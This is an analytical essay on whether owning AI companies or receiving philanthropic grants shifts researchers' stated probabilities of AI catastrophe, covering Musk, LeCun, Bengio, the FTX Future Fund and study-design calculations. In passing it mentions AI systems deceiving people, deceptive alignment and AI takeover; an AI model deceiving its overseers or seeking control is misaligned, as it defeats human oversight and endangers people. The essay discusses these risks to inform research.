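Musk warned about AI long before he started xAI. In 2014 he called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit, on the theory that people who cared about safety should build the technology themselves. He left its board in 2018.

| Date | Event or statement |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Rolling Stone reports him telling staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that there is perhaps a 5–10% chance of making AI safe |
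| 9 March 2023 | xAI is incorporated in Nevada |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter that he signed calls for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| July 2023 | He announces xAI, and says he would pause advanced AI if he could but that this isn't realistic |
| March 2024 | He puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10–20%, and expects the good to outweigh the bad |
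| February 2025 | He gives a 20% chance of annihilation |
| Autumn 2026 | An undated estimate of about 10–30% is still in circulation |

Musk incorporated xAI in March, 13 days before the pause letter, but didn't announce it until July. Dating the company from July would make the letter evidence of his views before he founded it, and his later statement that a pause was unrealistic would fit the claim that owning a lab makes people more reassuring. But he already had an AI company when he called for a pause, and a pause would have held back his rivals while he caught up. xAI had no model to stop training, so it gave up almost nothing when he signed. The letter therefore doesn't show whether his worry was sincere or commercial. Musk's calls for restraint since xAI has had advanced models are better evidence, because a general slowdown would now affect his company too.

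Musk's probabilities don't show whether founding xAI changed his estimate of the risk either. His estimates from 2024 and 2025 are close to each other, but both came after the founding, and neither can be compared with an earlier figure for the same outcome. His earlier figure was a 5–10% chance of making AI safe, and AI could be unsafe without ending humanity. Treating the apparent 90–95% chance of failure as his P(doom) would wrongly suggest a fall of 70 to 85 points after he founded xAI. When he gave the 5–10% figure, he was also speaking to employees of a company he had presented as part of the answer to superhuman AI, so he had a reason to sound alarmed.

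In July 2023, Musk took the position that AI is very dangerous and that he should therefore build it. This position was already visible in 2015. By then he had also invested in DeepMind, which later became part of Google, so even his early warnings came from someone with a stake in AI.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun started from the opposite view. He joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which humans evolved for other reasons. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of an AI takeover were preposterous. By April 2024 he was putting the risk below 0.01%, lower than the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

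Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). It develops "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world and use those predictions to plan. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he called large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence and said that some people at Meta would have preferred him not to say so. AMI describes the systems it wants to build as controllable and safe.

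LeCun made both the technical argument and the safety claim before he founded AMI, so this is another case in which the belief predates the company. He set out the design in a June 2022 paper. The design gives an AI system fixed basic drives that training can't alter, and he later presented built-in limits of this kind as the way to keep powerful AI under control.

LeCun's commercial interests changed, though. At Meta, which was developing language models and releasing them freely, dismissing the danger helped his employer. At AMI, he gains if people think his competitors' language models are limited or unsafe, as long as they trust his alternative. Separate risk estimates from him for language models and for systems like AMI's would show whether he has become harsher about his competitors' technology than about his own.

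LeCun's estimate could fall a long way and still fit his published figure of "below 0.01%", much as Carlsmith's could within "double-digit". LeCun doesn't seem to have given a new probability since leaving Meta. His case could hardly show whether founding a company makes people more reassuring, because he had almost no room left to become more so. An increase in alarm would be easier to detect.

### Shares assigned at random

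Besiroglu, Musk and LeCun all chose to own part of an AI company, so their views could have led to the ownership. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, ruled out this kind of self-selection by assigning financial assets at random. They recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the election of March 2015, when left and right were divided mainly over peace negotiations with the Palestinians. A control group of 309 got nothing. They offered the other 1,036 either Israeli or Palestinian shares, or vouchers for buying shares, worth about $50 or $100.

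The participants traded for up to seven weeks. Each week they could buy or sell up to 10% of their holdings, and anyone who ignored the weekly prompt lost that 10%. Jha and Shayo sent the political questions in separate surveys so that participants wouldn't connect them to the trading. This seems to have worked, because only one participant mentioned the election when asked what researchers could learn from the financial study.

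In the control group, 24.8% voted for left-wing parties, which favoured restarting the peace process, and 35.8% for right-wing parties. Among those assigned assets, 30.9% voted left and 31.2% voted right. After adjustment for earlier votes and personal characteristics, the assets raised the left's share by 5.9 percentage points and lowered the right's by 4.4, though the second result was only marginally significant. About 19% of the people offered assets never took part, so the effect on the left's share among those who did was about 7.3 points (5.9 divided by 0.81).

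The study also shows how large a gap selection might produce. Even in the control group, people who had traded shares before the experiment were 9–10 points more likely to vote left, and an observer might have attributed the whole gap to their shares.

Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the result. Peace initiatives tend to raise share prices, so someone holding shares on election day could profit from a left-wing victory. To test whether this mattered, Jha and Shayo made a third of the treated group cash out the weekend before the vote. The effect on them was no smaller, and if anything larger. The assets seem to have worked by changing what people thought about, since participants followed financial news more closely and became more willing to make concessions for peace. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

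This is good evidence that a financial stake can change someone's political opinions without the person consciously voting for their own profit. It also suggests that selling the stake may not change the opinions back. If a researcher leaves a lab and sells every share, having owned them could still influence the researcher's views. In that case, anyone who expected an immediate reversal would wrongly conclude that the shares had never affected those views.

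The result is much weaker evidence of how big the effect on a founder would be. The $50 portfolios had almost as much effect as the $100 ones, so there is no trend to extrapolate to a stake worth millions, and Jha and Shayo warn that larger stakes might create the direct self-interest that they didn't find. The effect also tended to be stronger among people with no recent trading experience. Barnett and LeCun had argued about AI for years before founding their companies, and probably had firmer opinions about it than a new investor has about the economic costs of a conflict. Participants also traded weekly, so following the market may have changed their minds, rather than owning the shares.

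The experiment also doesn't show which way a founder's views would move. Owning shares in banks and telephone companies made Israelis more aware of how conflict could hurt the economy. Owning shares in an AI company might make a founder think more about the benefits lost through delay, or about accidents that would ruin the company. Barnett was already writing about the benefits lost through delay in 2023, well before Mechanize existed.

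A similar experiment could randomly assign half of a group of AI researchers a small holding of shares in AI companies and the other half a small holding in a fund that excludes those companies. A separate survey would measure their views on AI risk. If the first group's risk estimates fell relative to the second's, owning AI shares would be the likely reason. But founding a company also brings new colleagues, investors to persuade and legal duties, and the experiment would not measure their effects.

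## Gaining and losing philanthropic money: the FTX Future Fund and LawZero

The Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. It paid for work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's long-term future. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the Fund collapsed too, and many AI researchers lost funding at once. The grantees' opinions about AI did not cause the collapse, which rules out reverse causation, and the Fund had already published many of their names. Nobody has randomly assigned money to AI researchers to see how it affects their opinions. The collapse is the closest thing to a natural experiment on philanthropic funding, although a careful study of it might still reveal very little.

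### What the Fund gave and what it left unpaid

The Fund launched in February 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that it planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion, and that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. AI received a fairly small share. Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI. Those 76 included $37,500 for one person's safety research, $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematics professor and his students and collaborators to work on alignment, and up to $250,000 for AI Impacts to repeat its survey of AI researchers. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the Fund's total for AI safety at about $32 million by August.

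*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a much larger figure from the New York Times, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. But $500 million of this was an investment that Anthropic had already received, so that part doesn't belong in a study of lost grants.

The Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted by Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, they said they were devastated that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. There doesn't seem to be a public total for the unpaid AI grants, and it can't be calculated from the award figures because they don't show how much recipients had already received.

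Some people who had received their money risked losing it too. When a firm goes bankrupt, its administrators can demand back some of what it paid out shortly beforehand (a clawback). According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August 2022, three months before the filing. The American Bankruptcy Institute summarised a Reuters report that some researchers at top universities never got the money the Fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

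Other funders lessened the harm to grantees. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose FTX money had fallen through, and some grantees already had several donors. Longterm Wiki's *Funding from FTX* describes the disclosure of FTX money by Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which also received about $2.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2022. Losing the Future Fund was a setback for an organisation like that, but someone living on a single grant might have to find another job.

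### A study of the grantees

The Fund's website has gone, but the Internet Archive has copies of its grant lists from October and November 2022. An investigator could proceed like this:

1. Find every named person with an AI grant, and record how much they received, when, how much they never got and how much they repaid.
2. Match each of them with a researcher of similar seniority and interests whose money came from another donor or a university.
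3. Collect what both groups said about AI risk in the year before 11 November 2022 and the year after.
4. Remove the names, dates and references to funding, and give the statements to coders who don't know who lost money. They should score probabilities of catastrophe separately from forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive.
5. Subtract the comparison group's change from the grantees' change, which is the difference-in-differences.

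If philanthropic money rewards alarm, the grantees' stated risk should fall relative to the comparison group's. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

The clawbacks suggest a variation that compares grantees only with each other. A grantee whose payment arrived in late July was more likely to keep it than one whose payment arrived in late August, and the difference in timing probably had more to do with paperwork than with anybody's opinion of AI. Comparing the two groups would remove many of the differences between people the Fund chose and people it didn't. The investigator should sort grantees by payment date and not by who repaid, since people who volunteered to return money may differ from those who waited. The weakness is that few AI grants can have been paid within a few weeks of the cut-off.

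Beckstead and colleagues also mention that the Fund assigned people partly at random to two grantmaking programmes, which is closer to a real experiment. In one, more than 100 people received budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to pass on to projects they liked, and the Fund paid them partly according to the volume and quality of their grants. In the other, more than 50 others could recommend grants but had no budget. An investigator with the Fund's records of who was in the draw could test whether controlling a donor's money changes what someone says about AI, though more than half of those with budgets hadn't made any grants by June.

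### ChatGPT, other donors and the next application

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy filing. Nearly all the statements in the "after" year therefore come from people who had just seen AI improve dramatically. The comparison group saw it too, but may have reacted differently, because small FTX grants often went to students and people starting out in the field, who may change their minds more easily than established researchers. If ChatGPT raised the grantees' risk estimates by 10 points and the comparison group's by 6, the difference would hide a 4-point fall caused by the lost money. Using only statements from the 19 days before ChatGPT would avoid this problem, but grantees had more urgent things to write about in those weeks, and anyone expecting a clawback had a reason to keep quiet.

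The collapse also affected the comparison group. Researchers with other donors lost a possible source of future grants, a fund that had talked of giving away up to $1 billion a year, and they now had to compete with the FTX grantees for the remaining funding. If this changed their claims too, the comparison would understate the effect of losing money.

Replacement funding shrinks the effect further. Suppose that losing all philanthropic income would lower a researcher's stated risk by 10 points, and that the effect is proportional to the loss. If the Fund provided half the researcher's income and other donors replaced 60% of what was lost, the expected fall is

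10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 points

A 2-point fall is far smaller than the day-to-day variation in Christiano's answers, so detecting it in an average would require very many grantees. Many of the 76 AI grants can't contribute to that average, because they went to organisations, competitions or students with no published views.

The most awkward problem is that losing a grant doesn't end a researcher's dependence on donors. Someone who has to find new money by the spring may care more about what donors think than someone with two years of funding left. If donors do reward alarm, the collapse could have made grantees sound more alarmed. The theory could therefore fit grantees sounding less alarmed, more alarmed or the same, depending on whether they were still looking for grants. Studying only those who left for jobs that donors don't pay for might avoid this problem, but it would bring back reverse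 causation, because people who had become less worried about AI were probably more willing to leave.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Seven weeks before the collapse, the Fund offered to pay anyone who could show it was wrong about AI. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* described prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million, with the largest for published arguments that moved the Fund's probabilities far enough in either direction. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can replace human labour cheaply. The first line concerns humanity going extinct or permanently losing most of its potential because it loses control of AGI.

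| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

The estimates were Nick Beckstead's own. He explained that the Fund was about to allocate hundreds of millions of dollars based on beliefs that outsiders had barely examined, and that all its AI work might be "a misguided sideshow."

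The terms actually made it easier to win by being reassuring. Moving the estimate of catastrophe from 15% to 7% takes a shift of 0.85 in log-odds, against 1.12 for moving it to 35%. For the $1.5 million prizes the shifts are 1.74 and 2.83. Another way to see this is to imagine that Beckstead goes on reading entries until his estimate reaches either 7% or 35%. If he weighs arguments without bias, his average final estimate has to be 15%, because if he expected to end up higher or lower he should have moved already. Writing q for the chance that he finishes at 35%,

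0.35q + 0.07(1 − q) = 0.15

so q is about 29%, and a sceptic wins the other 71% of the time.

The Fund planned to judge the entries itself, though critics would deny that the funders weigh arguments without bias. Beckstead wrote that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. The Fund also arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to review some entries independently. If the panel thought a losing entry had deserved one of the largest prizes, the Fund promised to pay its author at least $200,000.

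The competition was due to close on 23 December, but the Fund no longer existed by then. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists posts that people had already written for the competition, including Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk and an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman on why AI won't take over the world by outwitting everyone. Grace co-led the AI Impacts survey that critics thought exaggerated the danger, and the Fund was paying for an earlier round of it.

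According to *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller competition partly so that this work wouldn't go to waste. It attracted 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six winners, who shared $225,000. One of the two top prizes went to an argument that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to a critique of a popular evolutionary argument for sudden catastrophe. Two other winning entries were titled "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" and "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe".

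These competitions show that funders don't pay only for alarm, but leave open the more plausible claim that funders pay more for it. A critic who wins $50,000 still needs an income the following year, and in AI safety that usually means a grant from someone who thinks the problem is serious. In a comment on the forum copy of *Announcing the Winners*, the organiser agreed that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the point had been to find the best challenges, but said that the entries hadn't changed the judges' views much.

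Open Philanthropy's support for the Forecasting Research Institute is better evidence. The institute had run a tournament on existential risks, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own view of AI and rewarded with a further $75,000. Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research, enough to pay salaries. It did so in December 2022, after the tournament but before the institute published its full write-up, so the larger grant wasn't a reward for the published findings. To find out whether more alarmed researchers get more funding on average, someone would have to compare grant renewals for researchers whose risk estimates had fallen with renewals for equally productive researchers whose estimates had risen.

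The competitions also complicate the study of the FTX grantees. Entrants had a reason to argue for a view further from the funder's than the one they held, as Beckstead acknowledged in a footnote. The Fund's competition falls in the "before" year, and Open Philanthropy's, which closed in May 2023, falls in the "after" year. Coders would have to exclude the entries, or they might mistake an essay written for a sceptics' prize for a change of mind.

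Beckstead's published 15% estimate makes a better test possible, because a grantee who wants to please a funder might do better by agreeing with the funder's estimate than by sounding as worried as possible. Suppose one grantee privately thinks the risk is 5% and another thinks it is 50%. If funders reward alarm, both should give higher estimates while they have the grant. If funders reward agreement, the first should go up and the second should come down. The average change could then be zero even though the money influenced both grantees, so an investigator should also check whether grantees' estimates move closer to the funder's.

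### Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

Bengio gained philanthropic money in 2025, well after he became publicly alarmed about AI. He had signed the same pause letter as Musk in March 2023 and given his 20% estimate that July. He launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to design safer AI, on 3 June 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported that it had $30 million in backing. According to LawZero (2025), its donors during incubation included Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, and it grew out of a change Bengio made to his research in 2023.

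Bengio became worried about two years before the grants arrived, so they can't explain his change of view unless he was already hoping for them. It looks much more like selection, with donors who fear AI choosing a famous scientist who had come to fear it too. One of those donors, the Future of Life Institute, had organised the pause letter that Bengio signed.

At the launch, Bengio was still warning that AI might be able to create extremely dangerous bioweapons as early as the next year, and that future systems could defeat people with deceptions they don't anticipate (The Decoder, *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*). Seven months later, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He had felt desperate in 2023 because he had no idea how to solve the problem,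 but was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. His proposed system, Scientist AI, would learn to make honest predictions about the world without acting in it or having goals, and could supervise AI systems that do act.

This is the opposite of what the claim about philanthropic money predicts, since he gained grants and became more hopeful. But LawZero's donors aren't paying for alarm alone. They are paying for a solution, and they need to believe both that the danger is serious and that Bengio can reduce it. If s is the chance that Scientist AI works and the companies adopt it,

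overall risk = s × (risk with it) + (1 − s) × (risk without it)

Suppose the risk is 5% if LawZero's idea works and 30% if it doesn't. If Bengio raises his probability that it works from 10% to 50%, his overall risk estimate falls from 27.5% to 17.5%, even though he thinks ordinary AI development is just as dangerous as before. (These numbers are invented, since he gave none in the interview.) Greater confidence in the idea would also help LawZero raise money. He could sincerely have learned from his research that the idea is promising, as he says he did, or he could be overconfident about his own project, as founders tend to be. We can't tell which from the interview, which appeared on the day LawZero announced its new board.

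His warnings about other companies' systems hadn't softened. He told Goldman that AI agents may become less predictable and far more dangerous as they become more autonomous. He also said that a safe design could still become a "tool of domination" in the wrong hands. So his optimism seems to be mostly about Scientist AI, and he admitted that others who worry about catastrophic risk don't generally share it. To compare his views with those of July 2023, someone would need to ask him the same question again, and then ask how he would answer if Scientist AI failed.

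Bengio has his own theory of how interests distort beliefs, which concerns self-image rather than money. He said that people at AI companies don't allow themselves thoughts that threaten their self-image, and that he did the same with his own research until he began to wonder whether his children would have a future. If he is right, his largest bias disappeared in 2023 while he kept the same professorship, so a study of funding changes would have missed it. His theory also applies to LawZero, because devoting an organisation to an idea gives him another reason to think the idea works.

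### The same drugs under different sponsors

Bengio's confidence would be easier to judge if a team with no stake in Scientist AI had tested the same design. Medicine has many comparisons of this kind. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares psychiatric drug trials that tested the same two drugs against each other but had different sponsors. The drug company Wyeth, for instance, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a competitor's drug, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that had other funding.

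Her method is another difference-in-differences. In trials where the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine was involved, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials where it wasn't, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for that comparison is therefore 14 points. Oostrom combined such comparisons across 509 published trials with a regression of the form

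efficacy = b*sponsored + (effect of this drug in this pairing) + controls + error

She compared each drug's results only with its own results in other trials against the same rival drug. She found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial, an increase of 0.17 standard deviations relative to an average advantage of 0.35.

Pairing like with like mattered because companies also sponsored better drugs and tested them against weaker rivals. Without it, an investigator would have confused those choices with the effect of sponsorship. The trials may still have differed in unobserved ways, but sponsored and unsponsored trials were similar in dose, length, size and how ill the patients were, and adjusting for such characteristics barely changed the result.

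Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from which trials companies published. They were much more likely to publish a trial if their drug had done well. Oostrom looked up 163 registered antidepressant trials and found results for only 23% of them, so there may be three missing trials for every one with results. If the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she could find, including them would shrink the effect by about 90%. This estimate has wide margins of error, but it suggests that the money mainly changed which results doctors saw.

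The 49% figure doesn't apply to AI risk. Wyeth earned more if Effexor looked good, but a donor who funds safety research doesn't get richer when P(doom) goes up. Trial results are also based on counts of patients, whereas P(doom) is an opinion. Selective publication may still distort how worried researchers appear. If a grantee drafts two alarming essays and two reassuring ones in a year and publishes only the alarming pair, they will look more worried than a colleague who publishes all four, even if the two agree about everything. Coders who scored their published statements would record a difference in belief.

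The sponsorship effect became smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and habits were changing at the same time. Funders of AI research could try something similar. Before a grant starts, the researcher would register a few questions about AI risk, with exact definitions, and agree to publish answers every year, including after the money ends. Anyone could then see if an answer was missing.

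## How many usable cases exist and how many a study would need

No AI funder seems to have run a scheme like that, so a study of a move's effect must currently rely on what researchers happened to say in public. The best-known public list of P(doom) estimates included 39 people in early November 2026. At least 23 of them have joined, left, founded or sold an AI company or AI research organisation since 2010 (Aaronson, Altman, Amodei, Bengio, Christiano, Critch, Duvenaud, Hassabis, Hendrycks, Hinton, Hubinger, Irving, Karnofsky, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Leahy, LeCun, Legg, Leike, Mann, Mostaque, Musk and Shear). They would make a decent sample, but almost none of their estimates are usable.

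### What the public record holds

| Test | People who pass |
|---|---|
| On the list | 39 |
| The figure has a date | 30 |
| The figure is a single number, not a range or a limit | 16 |
| At least one relevant move since 2010 | 23 or more |
| Some number from each side of a move | 4 |
| The same outcome, time span and conditions on each side | 1 |

The list usually has one figure per person, so the last two rows also draw on interviews and posts discussed in earlier sections. Four people gave a number both before and after a move, namely Christiano, Kokotajlo, Musk and Dan Hendrycks. Kokotajlo's and Musk's figures measure different things before and after. Only Christiano's figures, from 2019 and 2021, are comparable, and they are consistent with no change.

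Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that depends on donors. In December 2023 he put his P(doom) above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier, according to a footnote on the list. In between, he had gone from doctoral student to director. A critic of philanthropic funding would predict such a rise, which is 60 percentage points (2.8 in log-odds). But the earlier figure has no source of its own and may be a recollection, and nothing shows that it covers the same outcome. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the two dates and could also have raised his estimate.

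Several other entries can't be used, although they look useful. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, led a safety team at Anthropic, left, and gave an estimate of 85% in April 2025. If he had also given estimates before he joined and while he was there, his move from university to lab and back would allow the same test of leaving and returning as Christiano's. No earlier figure seems to exist, so his estimate when he joined Anthropic could have been 40% or 95%.

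The list dates the 5–50% estimate from Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, to May 2025, but that is when an editor looked up the source, an interview from May 2011. Legg gave the estimate before Google bought DeepMind, and the listed date puts it long after. Emmett Shear's 5–50% has no date, so it could come from before or after the few days in November 2023 when he ran OpenAI. The list describes Leike as a researcher at Anthropic, but he gave his 10–90% estimate while at OpenAI.

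Neither Carlsmith, whose record is better than almost anyone's, nor Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is on the list. Nanda gave a figure in 2026, in a series of interviews filmed by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade filmed 22 current and former lab employees and had released 12 of the interviews. It admits that the sample isn't representative, because it approached people it knew, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were overrepresented. This matters less for a study of moves than for a poll, because each interview with someone still at a lab provides a dated "before" statement in case that person leaves.

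### How many movers are enough

Suppose each mover's estimate changes by some amount in log-odds, and these changes have a standard deviation of s. The average change among n movers then has a standard error of s/√n. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the average has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to clear that bar four times out of five, the true effect d has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. So d = (1.96 + 0.84) * s/√n, or

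n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 * s^2 / d^2

If s is 1 and d is 0.5, n is 31.4, so the study needs 32 movers. An effect of 0.5 would take someone from 10% to about 15%, or from 20% to about 29%.

With a comparison group of equal size to account for shared news, the variance doubles, and the study needs 63 movers and 63 non-movers. (An investigator also has to estimate s from the same people, which raises the requirements slightly, to 34 without a comparison group and 64 in each group with one.)

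| Spread of changes (s) | True effect (d) | Movers alone | Movers and non-movers, in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 32 | 63 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 71 | 142 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 126 | 251 |

A spread of 1 is an assumption, though not a pessimistic one. Christiano says his answers can vary by about 0.7 in either direction from day to day. If a typical researcher's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two answers from the same researcher has a standard deviation of √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1, even if the researcher's views haven't changed.

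Including five non-movers for every mover reduces the number of movers a study needs from 63 to 38, alongside 190 non-movers. However many non-movers it adds, the study still needs at least 32 movers.

Four movers have any figures from both sides of their move, and a study of four could reliably detect an average effect only if it were at least about 1.4 in log-odds, enough to take someone from 10% to 31%. With one mover, the effect would have to be about 2.8, enough to go from 10% to 65%. Even these calculations assume that the investigator already knows s. The effect could be much smaller, as with the imagined FTX grantee whose stated risk fell by 2 points, say from 20% to 18%, after losing part of an income. A study without a comparison group would need more than 460 grantees to detect an average effect that small, and the Future Fund made 76 AI grants and investments.

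The formula also assumes that the movers are independent, but researchers often leave in groups after the same quarrel and many conversations with each other, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. If 32 movers came in eight groups of four, and changes in views within a group had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 17 independent movers.

### When only the direction is known

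For researchers who never give a number, an investigator can use a sign test, which needs only the direction of each change. If a move has no effect, each person who shifts is as likely to go up as down, so the chance that all n of them go the same way is

p = 2 * (1/2)^n

The sign test is two-sided because a uniform shift in either direction would be equally striking. Five movers who all shift in the same direction give p = 0.06, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and six give 0.03, so a study needs at least six. If one mover shifts the opposite way, it needs nine in total (p = 0.04), because eight give 0.07.

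The test excludes people whose views don't change, so a study might need many more than six movers to find six who shifted. The direction of each shift also has to be measured relative to similar people who stayed put. Choosing the six after reading what they said would make the calculation worthless, since it is easy to find six people who left a lab and are alarmed about AI.

### An hour at Harvard

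Views can shift a lot without a change of job. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI will kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience did so for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

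They estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70% in about an hour, though no one had changed employer. That is a shift of 0.85 in log-odds, well above the smallest effect that a study of 32 movers could detect.

The median makes the shift look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only jump from the middle of one to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The poll was anonymous, but some may still have felt they should sound more worried after listening to Soares, who is a co-author of the paper. Since the second poll was on the same evening, it can't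 show whether the shift lasted a week.

Researchers who change jobs are also unlike most of that audience. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered one. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs, and the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Two people are too few to suggest that experts find the case unconvincing. The overall pattern does suggest that experienced researchers are harder to persuade in an hour, though a new job exposes them to colleagues' arguments all year.

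The practical danger in a before-and-after study is using an "after" statement that someone made on leaving a debate or conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has a better design for measuring such effects. Its 111 experts rated nine statements before and after a short, randomly assigned reading. Three of the readings warned about dangerous technology, and a news article that didn't mention extinction served as a baseline. The baseline lets an investigator separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering the same question twice.

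### Surveys of AI researchers

The public record contains few usable cases because nobody collected it for this purpose. Surveys could supply more if they followed the same people over time and recorded where they work.

One study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), has followed individual researchers. In 2019 the team contacted all 352 researchers who had answered a 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier forecasts. The year by which this group saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2062 to 2076, but with 49 people that 14-year shift was not statistically significant. The survey also asked how likely an "extremely bad" result such as extinction was, but the paper pools the panel's answers with those of new respondents, so it doesn't show how each person's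 estimate of the risk changed.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of machine intelligence, but this applies to the new respondents. In the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), Markus Anderljung, who was on Zhang's team, says that recontacted people got exactly the question they had answered in 2016. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the 2022 survey, agrees that the matched data are comparable. His own survey instead put the old questions to mostly new people.

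The AI Impacts surveys are much bigger, with four rounds between 2016 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that it writes to every author it can reach at a set of leading publication venues and keeps almost all the questions identical. In 2023 it got 2,778 responses, 15% of the people it contacted, and it can separate industry from academia. This is useful for estimating how opinion in the field changes. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. In log-odds that is 0.75, more than the 0.5 assumed for the effect of a move, so ignoring it could easily create or hide an effect. (People like round numbers, which makes the median jumpy.)

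Different people answer the survey each time, and lab staff are probably scarce in the sample because the leading companies now publish less at the venues it draws from. The survey also gives respondents randomly chosen versions of the extinction question. This helps test whether wording affects the group's answers, but it would add noise to a within-person comparison. Someone who got the version with a hundred-year limit in one round and the version without it in the next might change their answer only because the wording changed.

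AI Impacts could turn its 2023 survey into a panel by contacting the same people again, as long as it can still match names to answers. If 14% of them were usable matches, as in Zhang's study, the panel would have about 387 people. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) followed 60,701 AI researchers through their publications in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* and found that 4,751 of them, or 8%, had moved from universities and other public bodies to companies. At that rate, the panel would include about 30 movers, close to the minimum, and Zhang's 49 people would have included about four. Both estimates are probably too high, since the 8% covers whole careers of five years or more, and most companies aren't frontier labs.

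The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters every month, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Monthly answers could show whether a researcher's concern rose before or after a resignation. However, the waves cover different subjects, including robotics, the economy and security, so researchers may not answer questions about catastrophe every month.

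Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says that in late spring the institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This outcome is well defined, so people are much less likely to disagree about whether it has happened than about whether a future counts as doom.

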